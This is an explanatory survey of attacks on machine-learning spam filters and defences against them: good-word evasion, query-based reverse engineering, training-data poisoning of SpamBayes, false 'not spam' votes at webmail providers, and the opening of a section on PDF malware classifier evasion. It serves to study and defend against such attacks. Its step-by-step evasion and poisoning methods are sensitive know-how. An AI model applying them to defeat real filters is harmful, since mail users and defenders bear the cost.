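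Dictionary words worked when added in larger numbers, which contradicted Graham-Cumming's result. Wittel and Wu suggested that the training mail or the filters' scoring methods might explain the difference, and said a larger test was needed. Graham-Cumming relayed the criticism that their messages had very sparse headers, although most Bayesian filters rely heavily on header information. A test with one advertisement and two filters couldn't show how vulnerable statistical filters are in general.

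### Lowd and Meek's filters

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek ran a much larger study in 2005, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained filters on 500,000 messages from before 1 May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages from the following week, which had gone to different users. The filters had almost 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject and body, plus some from the headers.

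They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. Both filters are linear, but naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately by counting, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to make the correct labels of the training messages as probable as possible.

Lowd and Meek set the thresholds of both filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, to give a false positive rate of 10%. This is far too high for a real mailbox, but they attributed part of it to volunteers who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what counts as spam. The filters were more vulnerable at a 5% rate, which requires a higher threshold. At equal false positive rates, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

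To compare the two filters' weights, Lowd and Meek rescaled them so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 will then get this message through, along with the half of blocked spam that scores lower. The numbers of words they report are estimates based on this scale.

### Guessing without feedback

A spammer who cannot query the filter can still make educated guesses about which words to add. The crudest method, adding random dictionary words, made messages look more like spam. About 132 random words raised the naive Bayes score by 1, and about 555 raised the maximum entropy score by 1.

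Lowd and Meek explain this by noting that most email at the time was spam and that many spam messages already contained random words. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, add that people use a more restricted vocabulary in legitimate mail. Suppose "thimble" occurs in 10 of 250,000 spam messages, all of them padded with random words, and in 2 of 250,000 legitimate ones. The earlier padding has made the word evidence of spam. Its naive Bayes weight is the natural logarithm of 5, about +1.6, the same as that of "mortgage" in the earlier example.

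Common words work better, but many of them are also common in spam. The spammer can instead rank words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in spam. He doesn't need access to anyone's mailbox, because collections of English text and spam are public. The method closely resembles how naive Bayes computes its weights, so it gives him a rough copy of the filter.

Lowd and Meek tried both kinds of list with four sources of English. The table shows how many words a spammer would need to get half of the blocked spam through.

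| Source of English | Common words: naive Bayes | Common words: maximum entropy | Ranked against spam: naive Bayes | Ranked against spam: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

The headline figures for attacks without feedback, 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, are based on the best word source for each filter. But the best source for one filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer who doesn't know which filter he faces can't tell which source to use. If he guesses wrong, he needs 257 or 735 words, depending on the filter. A few hundred words is therefore a fairer estimate of what an attack without feedback requires.

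### Testing words near the threshold

A spammer with an account on the mail system can send test messages to himself and see which ones the filter blocks. This is label-only access, meaning he sees the verdict but not the score or any details of the model. He learns very little from most test messages. If his advertisement scores far above the threshold, adding one good word won't change the verdict, so he can't tell that the word helped.

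Lowd and Meek's solution was to start near the threshold. The attacker takes one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the verdict flips. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold, usually both close to it.

Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and the blocked message of the pair scores 2.1. If the attacker adds a word with a weight of −0.6, the score falls to 1.5 and the message passes, so he knows the word is good. If he adds a word with a weight of −0.05, the message stays blocked and he discards that word. Each query now tests one word, and he can stop once his list is long enough.

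With more queries, the attacker can also find the strongest good words by adding bad words to the message as counterweights. If a bad word with a weight of +0.5 raises the score from 2.1 to 2.6, only a good word with a weight of −0.6 or lower can get the message through. The attacker learns which good words outweigh which bad ones, but never the weights themselves.

Lowd and Meek ran each version 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

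| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Test queries are more worthwhile when the filter protects more mailboxes. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a list of good words that gets 10 million messages delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Wittel and Wu had also warned that an organisation is easier to attack when its users share one filter.

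### The more accurate filter was easier to defeat

The maximum entropy filter missed less spam than naive Bayes on the test set, but it did worse against an attacker who could send test queries. Even the version of the attack that used fewer queries needed only 20 words against maximum entropy, while the version that used more queries needed 29 against naive Bayes.

The reason is the difference in the filters' largest weights. The average good word had about the same weight in both, −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maximum entropy. But the strongest good feature had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, enough to cover almost two-thirds of the median gap by itself, compared with only −0.13 in naive Bayes. A spammer who can run tests will find the few very strong words, which one who guesses will mostly miss.

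Lowd and Meek tried to strengthen the maximum entropy filter by penalising large weights more heavily in training. The attacker then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter remained easier to defeat than naive Bayes. They expected an even heavier penalty to make the filter more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail.

Maximum entropy had the higher held-out accuracy of the two filters, but it was less safe against a spammer with an account on the system. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat overall for a spammer who could only guess, so neither filter was safer against every attacker. This single comparison on one collection of mail doesn't establish that accurate filters are always fragile, but it shows that the more accurate of two filters can be the worse choice once someone is attacking them.

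### The theory of reverse engineering

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs in general. They named the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

The attacker starts with an ideal item, such as the advertisement that would sell the most. A cost function a(x) measures how much he loses by sending x instead. He also has one item that the classifier c blocks and one that it passes, and he may submit any others as queries. His target is the cheapest item that gets through, which costs

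MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x that c classifies as legitimate

MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a family of cost functions if some method always finds an item with this cost using a polynomial number of queries, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the classifier and the two starting items. If the method only guarantees a cost of at most k times the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable.

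Under this definition, the attacker's task is easier than ordinary machine learning. He only has to find one message that passes the filter and differs little from the one he wants to send, rather than predict how the classifier will label most messages.

#### Features that can take any value

Suppose first that the features are continuous, like the length of a message, and that changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ. If the weight of the feature is wᵢ, closing a gap g with it alone costs

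g × aᵢ / |wᵢ|

The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the smallest aᵢ / |wᵢ|, which is the cost of reducing the score by one unit. To find that feature, the attacker starts from an item near the threshold and changes one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The size of the change needed reveals the feature's weight relative to the others. The attacker can measure it precisely with few queries by doubling the step until the verdict flips, then repeatedly halving the interval. Lowd and Meek proved that this makes continuous linear classifiers ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any positive ε, so the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes.

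#### Features that are either present or absent

Most spam filters register only whether a word occurs, so the attacker can't add a word such as "phoneme" gradually until the verdict flips. Lowd and Meek proved that for such Boolean features, determining whether a given feature can ever change a verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, a filter might have three words with weights 3, 5 and 9, a fourth word with a weight of 0.5, and a threshold of 8. The first two weights add up to exactly 8, so a message with both words just passes, and adding the fourth word gets it blocked. If the threshold is 10 instead, no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to it, so the fourth word never changes the result. Finding out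 whether the fourth word matters therefore means solving the subset-sum problem. With three other words there are eight combinations to check, and each further word doubles the number.

This result gives the defender little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and a word that almost never changes a verdict is of no use to the spammer anyway. Lowd and Meek also proved that Boolean linear classifiers are ACRE 2-learnable if every change counts equally. The attacker starts from a message that passes and lists the changes that separate it from his ideal advertisement. He drops any change he doesn't need and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still passes. When he can do neither, his list is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

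For example, suppose the best disguise needs 10 changes and the attacker is stuck with one that uses 21, none of which appear in the best disguise.

1. Since he can't drop any single change, the first 20 of his changes don't close the gap by themselves.
2. Group these 20 into 10 pairs. At least one pair must contribute less than a tenth of the gap.
3. The 10 changes in the best disguise do close the gap, so at least one of them contributes a tenth or more.
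4. Replacing the weak pair with this change leaves a message that still passes with only 20 changes, so the attacker wasn't stuck after all.

The guarantee depends on every word having the same cost, so it wouldn't cover the earlier example, where cost was counted by the letter and "phoneme" cost more than "noun".

#### The spam experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean method on the two Hotmail filters. Each run started from one spam message and one legitimate message, and the attacker could use the 23,000 dictionary words, 1,000 common words or 1,000 random words from the filter's features. They ran each combination 1,000 times and compared the results with the true minimum, which they computed from the weights.

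| Words allowed | Filter | Median changes | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

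The worst result was 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guarantee of 2. The table leaves out the runs in which the attacker never found a pair of messages on opposite sides of the threshold. These made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy. If they count as failures, the share of maximum entropy runs that came within 17% of the minimum could be as low as 36%. A real attacker could try again with a different pair of messages, so these failures would mostly delay him.

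The median attack on naive Bayes with the full dictionary took 261,000 queries to disguise a single message. The good-word method needed about 62,000 queries to produce a word list that works on many messages. The theory is therefore less useful for carrying out attacks than for showing that a linear filter has no general protection against someone who can query it.

A curved boundary doesn't give that protection either. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers for which either the blocked or the passed items form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. One example is a detector that encloses normal data in a sphere. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. But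 the paper showed that an attacker can find an evasion that needs close to the smallest possible change with only a polynomial number of queries, if the size of a change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, because he can leave most of the boundary unexplored. For linear classifiers, one of the paper's methods also needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's.

These results assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any point in feature space, but a spammer has to write an actual email with the right features. A later method, the "magic word" attack, computes the best changes in feature space and then looks for words that produce them. According to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), this attack worked against traditional filters even when the attacker knew little or nothing about them.

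### Hiding or blurring the answers

Graham-Cumming points out that attacks with queries fail if the spammer gets no feedback, and lists web bugs, non-delivery reports and server error messages as channels to close. This can work for a company's private filter, but it is harder for a public mail service, where the spammer can open an account and check his own inbox.

The defender could instead make the filter return some wrong verdicts deliberately. Lowd and Meek agree that this would defeat their methods as written, but expect an attacker to adjust. If each verdict is wrong with a fixed probability, he can repeat the test and take the majority. If 10% of verdicts are wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. The attacker has to send five times as many test messages, while every user puts up with the extra errors. The defender could add noise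 only near the threshold, but the attacker could then infer from inconsistent verdicts that he is close to it. Lowd and Meek tested none of this, and their theory paper left noisy classifiers as an open question. Vorobeychik and Li's later work on mixing two filters gives a partial answer, since the mixture hinders reconstruction only to the extent that the filters disagree.

A filter might also detect the attack by looking for a list of unrelated words. Lowd and Meek thought this would fail because a spammer can search the web for paragraphs with many good words, or have a program build sentences around them. Language models have since made fluent padding easy to produce. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tests six deep-learning filters against AI-written paragraphs, as well as attacks on single characters, words and sentences.

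### Judging the parts of a message separately

Good words work because a linear filter lets innocent words cancel incriminating ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tried to prevent this by splitting each message into parts and treating it as spam if any part is spam. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the single parts are spam, then

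P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose the advertisement has a spam probability of 95% and the added words 1%. The formula gives the whole message a probability of just over 95%. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, naive Bayes multiplies the odds of the two parts, which gives about 16%.

The training data only has labels for whole messages, so the algorithm has to work out which parts are responsible. This approach is known as multiple-instance learning. How well it works depends on how the filter splits the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods, of which two show the range:

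- **Split-half** cuts the message in the middle, on the assumption that spammers put their good words at the beginning or the end.
- **Split-term** sorts the words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups according to how often each occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Added good words end up in the legitimate group and leave the spammy group unchanged.

They sorted 36,674 messages by date, divided them into 11 blocks, trained on each block and tested on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test blocks. They adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of the blocked messages were spam.

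| Filter | Detection rate, no attack | Detection rate, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Since half of the spam was unaltered, a filter that missed every disguised message would still detect about 50% of spam. Split-term did far better under attack, but it missed 3.7% of spam when nobody was attacking, compared with 1.4% for logistic regression. When Jorgensen and colleagues made it ignore everything except the spammy words, adding good words had no effect, but it never caught more than 75.7% of spam. A filter can't disregard the innocent words because it needs them to recognise legitimate mail.

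Jorgensen and colleagues also attacked their own defence. Scattering good words throughout the message instead of appending them reduced the detection rate of split-half from 67.3% to 50.6%. Split-term ignores the position of words, so scattering them was no more effective against it than appending them. In another test, an attacker who knew the training data and the features added every available good word to all spam. Split-term then caught 74.3% of spam and logistic regression only 5.7%, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

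None of these attacks exploited split-term's obvious weakness, its dependence on recognising spammy words. The study excluded misspelled and disguised words, which are one of Graham's two ways past a filter. The 92.7% figure is therefore evidence that split-term resists added words, but not that it would resist a spammer who knew how it worked.

In the same study, a filter based on data compression seemed fairly resistant at first because it happened to read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and the good words came at the end. When Jorgensen and colleagues let it read 10,000 bytes, its detection rate under attack dropped to 62.7%.

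### Retraining

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was to retrain the filter often, so that overused good words lose their value.

To test this, they divided their 10,000 test messages into two halves. They disguised the spam in the first half with words from the 1,000-word lists that the query attacks had found, adding words to each message until it passed the filter or they had added 100 words. They added this half to the training data with extra weight and retrained the filters. Then they disguised the spam in the second half and compared the original filters with the retrained ones.

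Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam under attack, depending on the word list, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After retraining, each filter blocked an amount of disguised spam within 1.4% of the amount of original spam it had blocked before any attack. These figures are slightly too favorable to the filters, because Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight that gave the best results on the test data.

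The more serious limitation is that the word lists came from the old filters. Lowd and Meek don't report querying the retrained filters for new lists, so their experiment shows that retraining neutralises words the spammer has already used, but not how hard it would be to find others. The retrained filter is still linear, and by their own theory an attacker can search a fixed linear filter efficiently. He may also have plenty of words left, since the query attacks had collected as many as 5,000 from the same dictionary.

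Jorgensen and colleagues confirmed that retraining helps. After they added 30 good words to half of the spam in the training data, good words in a new message made the filters more likely to catch it. They warned of the same limit, which is that retraining works only if later spam contains the good words used in the training spam.

The protection retraining gives therefore depends on whether the defender can retrain faster than the attacker can find new good words. A new list took the attacker a few thousand queries, and the first 100 words often took fewer than 1,000. The defender has to collect examples of the new spam, label them and train again. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that the defender is faster, and call their experiment preliminary. A stronger test would repeat the query attack after every round of retraining and count the words and queries it needs. If these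 numbers rose from round to round, retraining would be making the filter harder to beat. If they stayed the same, retraining would only be forcing the spammer to change words, as in the repeated 2004 game, where the two sides cycled. Li and Vorobeychik's 2018 procedure does recompute the evasions in each round, but only for simulated spammers.

Retraining can also make a filter block legitimate mail, because the filter learns to treat the ordinary words a spammer added as signs of spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming got three spam messages padded with common words past POPFile, then marked them as spam, as any user would. POPFile then blocked a friendly note that contained the same words.

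## SpamBayes: attacks through the training mail

An attacker can deliberately cause errors like POPFile's by poisoning the training mail. Regular retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective against good words, but each retraining gives the attacker a new opportunity. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues measured how much damage such attacks could do to SpamBayes, which users had by then downloaded over 700,000 times.

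The threat model assumes that an organisation trains one filter on all its users' mail. The attacker can write any text in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and the filter always learns his messages as spam. That label is correct because nobody asked for the messages, so labelling the training mail carefully by hand would not keep the attack out. Training only on the filter's mistakes may not help either, because the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

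### Token scores and three verdicts

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, such as words, and gives each token w a raw score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = share of spam with w / (share of spam with w + share of legitimate mail with w)

A token that has occurred in only one or two messages could get an extreme score on very little evidence. SpamBayes therefore smooths the score by mixing in a prior value x:

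f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token, and s is the weight given to the prior. Suppose x is 0.5, s is 1, and the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. If "invoice" occurs in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones, its raw score is 0.09 and its smoothed score is 0.11.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes picks up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

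H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w))

S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log [1 − f(w)])

message score = (1 + H − S) / 2

Here χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per token. If the tokens point to spam, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so the message score is close to 1. If they point to legitimate mail, the score is close to 0. Conflicting evidence gives a score near 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

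Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a false positive. Users must either search a separate folder for such messages or pick them out from the unsure spam in their inbox, where the filter saves them little work.

### Poisoning the whole vocabulary

Suppose the attacker sends 101 messages that all contain "invoice", and the filter trains on them as spam. The word now occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises from 0.11 to 0.83. If the same happens to all five significant tokens in a legitimate message, the message's score rises from 0.01 to 0.97, and SpamBayes labels it spam.

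More common words are harder to poison. If "meeting" occurs in 20 spam and 200 legitimate messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.37. The less common words, whose scores rise most, include many of the work terms that Graham expected to protect each user's mail. An attacker who can include the whole dictionary doesn't need to know which words those are.

Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, so the best indiscriminate attack includes every possible token. Nelson and colleagues simulated this ideal attack and two practical approximations. One used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet discussions.

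Nelson and colleagues tested the attacks on the TREC 2005 corpus, which contains 92,189 messages based on mail from the energy company Enron. Adding 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list to a training set of 10,000, about 1% of the total, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked common misspellings and slang. The ideal attack soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. They concluded that even when attack messages made up 1% of the training set, most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on.

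Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 1% makes the attack look smaller than it was. At 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the other training mail, and the dictionary attack 7 times as many. At 101 messages, the ratios would be about half that. These ratios imply that ordinary messages averaged fewer than 300 tokens, while each attack message had at least 90,000.

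A limit on message length would therefore stop the attack in this form. An attacker using messages of ordinary length would need about 31,000 of them, three times the size of the training set, to include each of the 90,000 Usenet words in 101 messages. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to checks on size or word distribution, but they didn't test this.

### Poisoning one expected message

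A targeted attack needs far fewer words. To hide a rival's bid, a contractor can send the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. The attack can work even if he guesses only some of the words in the bid. In the five-token example, poisoning two tokens raises the message's score from 0.01 to 0.26, enough for an unsure verdict.

Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's tokens, the classification changed for 12 of the 20 targets (60%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points). The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the training mail, but they would be 6% of 5,000, so the size of the attack is slightly unclear. In a separate test with 100 attack messages and half of the tokens guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target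 32% of the time.

It makes sense for an attacker to send hundreds of messages to block a single email only if that email matters a lot, as a competing bid might. But the rest of the customer's mail arrives much as before, so he has little reason to suspect the filter.

### Testing each message before training on it

The first defence Nelson and colleagues proposed is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The defender trains a small filter twice, once with the message being tested and once without it, and compares the two versions' errors on other labelled mail. If including the message increases the errors enough, the defender leaves it out of the training data.

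They used 20 training messages and 50 test messages, and averaged the results over five random draws. In such a small training set, one bad message has a large effect. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the dictionary messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

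RONI didn't work against targeted attacks. It measures how much a training message harms the filter's classification of mail the defender already has, but the targeted email hasn't arrived yet and may not resemble any of that mail.

In a larger test two years later, the same group found that RONI again rejected every dictionary message, but also about 3% of harmless training mail. When there was no attack, using RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 97% to 95%, but raised the detection rate for spam from 80% to 87%. Training took about a hundred times as long, because the defender has to train and test several filters for each message. The group also warned that RONI might reject a new type of spam that a user had labelled correctly, which would slow the filter's response to drift. When the attacker knew every token of the target, RONI removed only a quarter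 of the attack messages, and the attack usually still succeeded.

RONI also needs training mail that the defender can trust. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) points out that the method is impractical if attack messages are already in the original training set, because the defender would have to consider an enormous number of ways to divide that set into clean and poisoned mail. The paper suggests detecting attack messages as outliers instead.

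Removing outliers works only if the attacker's messages look unusual. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks to get past several common outlier detectors. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the test error on an Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24%. Many earlier attacks, which didn't take defences into account, failed against the same detectors. A defence that stops all known attacks may therefore do much worse against an attacker who plans for it.

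### Moving the thresholds

The second defence keeps the poisoned messages but adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. If it didn't change the order of the scores, new thresholds could separate the two classes as well as before.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the training mail and scored the other half. For each possible threshold t, they computed

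g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

The function g(t) is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of a threshold t, and it rises as t rises. One version of the defence sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. The other version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, SpamBayes no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam under the dictionary attacks, and labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the training mail. The attack had mixed up the order of the messages' scores, and no choice of thresholds can restore it.

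### Was anyone poisoning filters?

Two years before these experiments, Graham-Cumming had asked whether poisoning was a real problem. He noticed that vendors' answers depended on what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters weren't Bayesian, said poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect.

Most of the published tests he reviewed were about getting spam delivered. An exception was a 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam in both the training and the test mail. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested ignoring common words or moving their scores towards neutral, since an attacker can guess these words most easily.

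Graham-Cumming also tried an attack of his own on a filter that trained on its own verdicts. He sent it spam messages whose bodies were each a single random eight-letter word. Every new word made the known spam words a smaller part of the spam the filter had seen, which lowered their estimated probabilities and so the scores of real spam. But he needed 341,700 such messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. Deleting rare words from the filter's records would have stopped the attack.

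He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The 2008 results weaken the claim that it was impractical, at least for an attacker who wants to cause false positives and can send very long messages. Both studies relied on experiments, which can't measure how often spammers were poisoning filters.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces four real emails that looked like dictionary or targeted attacks. None advertised anything, and three contained many different rare words. This is weak evidence of an attack because we don't know what the senders intended. They could equally have been testing which messages get through, or using a faulty program that left out the advertisement.

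### False votes at webmail providers

The clearest real-world evidence concerns attacks in which the filter learns the attacker's mail as legitimate. The 2008 threat model excluded these attacks. *Misleading Learners*, a follow-up on SpamBayes, added an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox. At a webmail service, an attacker can open accounts, send spam to them and mark it as "not spam".

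Gmail relied heavily on such reports. According to *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, it kept a reputation score for each source of mail, based on automatic verdicts and on users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It also used the clicks to learn new filtering rules. Many users rarely or never clicked either button. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most of it could enter the training data labelled as legitimate. When honest reports are scarce, false ones also have more influence, especially on messages already in the spam folder, where few real users would contradict them.

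Microsoft alleged in a 2010 lawsuit that a spammer had exploited this weakness in Hotmail. According to Scarrow's *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (2010), Microsoft accused Boris Mizhen and others of opening millions of accounts and hiring people to mark their spam as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that they allegedly moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly cited the statistics to Microsoft as proof that users wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it. These are one party's claims in a lawsuit, though they include Microsoft's embarrassing admission that the scheme had worked.

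Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found the same practice, which they called vote gaming, in four months of data from a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to cast "not spam" votes from accounts they had taken over. The researchers grouped accounts to identify 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. This is stronger evidence than the lawsuit because it comes from voting records, but it counts suspect accounts and doesn't measure how much extra spam reached users.

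Google reported similar attacks on Gmail several years later. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts to poison Gmail's filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them succeeded.

### Guarding user feedback

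Bursztein recommends that providers cap the number of training examples per user or give each further report from the same user less weight, so that a small group of accounts or network addresses can't supply much of the data. The attacker then needs more accounts. RIPE 64's *Abuse At Scale*, a set of slides on abuse of Gmail, gives the usual price of phone-verified accounts as $120 to $150 per thousand. At that price, a million false voters would cost at least $120,000. Spammers who take over existing accounts, as in the vote-gaming study, don't have to buy new ones.

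A provider can also give more weight to users whose past reports proved reliable. Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes a system that rates people by how often they have agreed with other recipients, so that it can act on the first few reports of a new attack. This is the vendor's description of its product. An attacker could try to earn a good rating by reporting honestly before starting to lie, but each account would then take more work.

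Other checks apply to the retrained filter as a whole. Bursztein suggests running it alongside the old one on the same mail, without acting on its verdicts, to see how much has changed. He also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must classify correctly before launch. Testing on this dataset takes much less computation than running RONI on every message, but it doesn't identify the poisoned examples. Like RONI, it can miss an attack on a single future email, because such an attack may leave every verdict on the golden dataset unchanged.

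False reports can also harm legitimate senders, for example when a company's competitors report its mail as spam. Bursztein therefore advises against penalising anyone based on user reports alone. The provider should first assess whether the reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence. These checks take time, and Taylor and colleagues note that phishing campaigns, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or bank details, can change their source and content from hour to hour.

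## PDFrate and Hidost: evading PDF malware classifiers

A spammer can add almost any word to an email without spoiling the advertisement, but a malicious document is harder to change because it must still open on the victim's computer and run the attacker's code. Researchers have measured how much this helps the defender by attacking two PDF malware classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost.

A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Malicious PDFs usually contain a script or another object that exploits a flaw in a particular PDF reader. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) cites 128 new flaws reported in Adobe's readers between January and early December 2015. Early detectors searched the scripts for malicious code, but malware authors found many ways to hide scripts, so later detectors analyzed the structure of the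 whole file.

### What the classifiers measured

Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou of George Mason University published PDFrate in 2012. It computes 202 features, including how many objects of each kind a file contains, their lengths and positions, and what the file records about its author and creation date. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then classifies the file. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the file has any fonts, and is trained on a random part of the training data using random selections of features. The score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious, and the usual threshold is 0.5.

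Hidost, which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published in 2013, ignores counts and lengths. It records which structural paths a file contains, where a path is the sequence of names that leads from the root of the tree to an object. Each of its 6,087 features is 1 if the path occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier is a support vector machine that compares a file x with selected training files xᵢ:

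score = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a legitimate one, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. With yes-or-no features, ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the number of paths on which the two files differ. A file scores above zero and counts as malicious if it resembles the malicious examples more than the legitimate ones. Hidost therefore isn't a linear filter, and no path has a fixed weight.

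Most of these features are correlated with malware but don't make a file malicious. Xu and colleagues give fonts as an example. Malware authors rarely put text in their files, so most malicious PDFs in the training data contain no fonts, while nearly every legitimate PDF has some. Office software also writes descriptive metadata into documents automatically, but people who build exploits by hand tend to leave it out. A classifier can use these differences to achieve excellent held-out accuracy, but an attacker can add a font without affecting the exploit. Smutz and Stavrou, who created PDFrate, later acknowledged the problem in *When a Tree Falls* (2016), which lists "features coincidental to malware" among those an attacker can mimic.

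### Feature space and problem space

Write z for a file, φ(z) for the list of features that the classifier computes from it, and f for the score. An attack in feature space only has to find a list x′ for which f(x′) is below the threshold. An attack in problem space has to produce a real file z′ that meets two conditions:

- f(φ(z′)) is below the threshold.
- z′ still opens and does the same harm as z.

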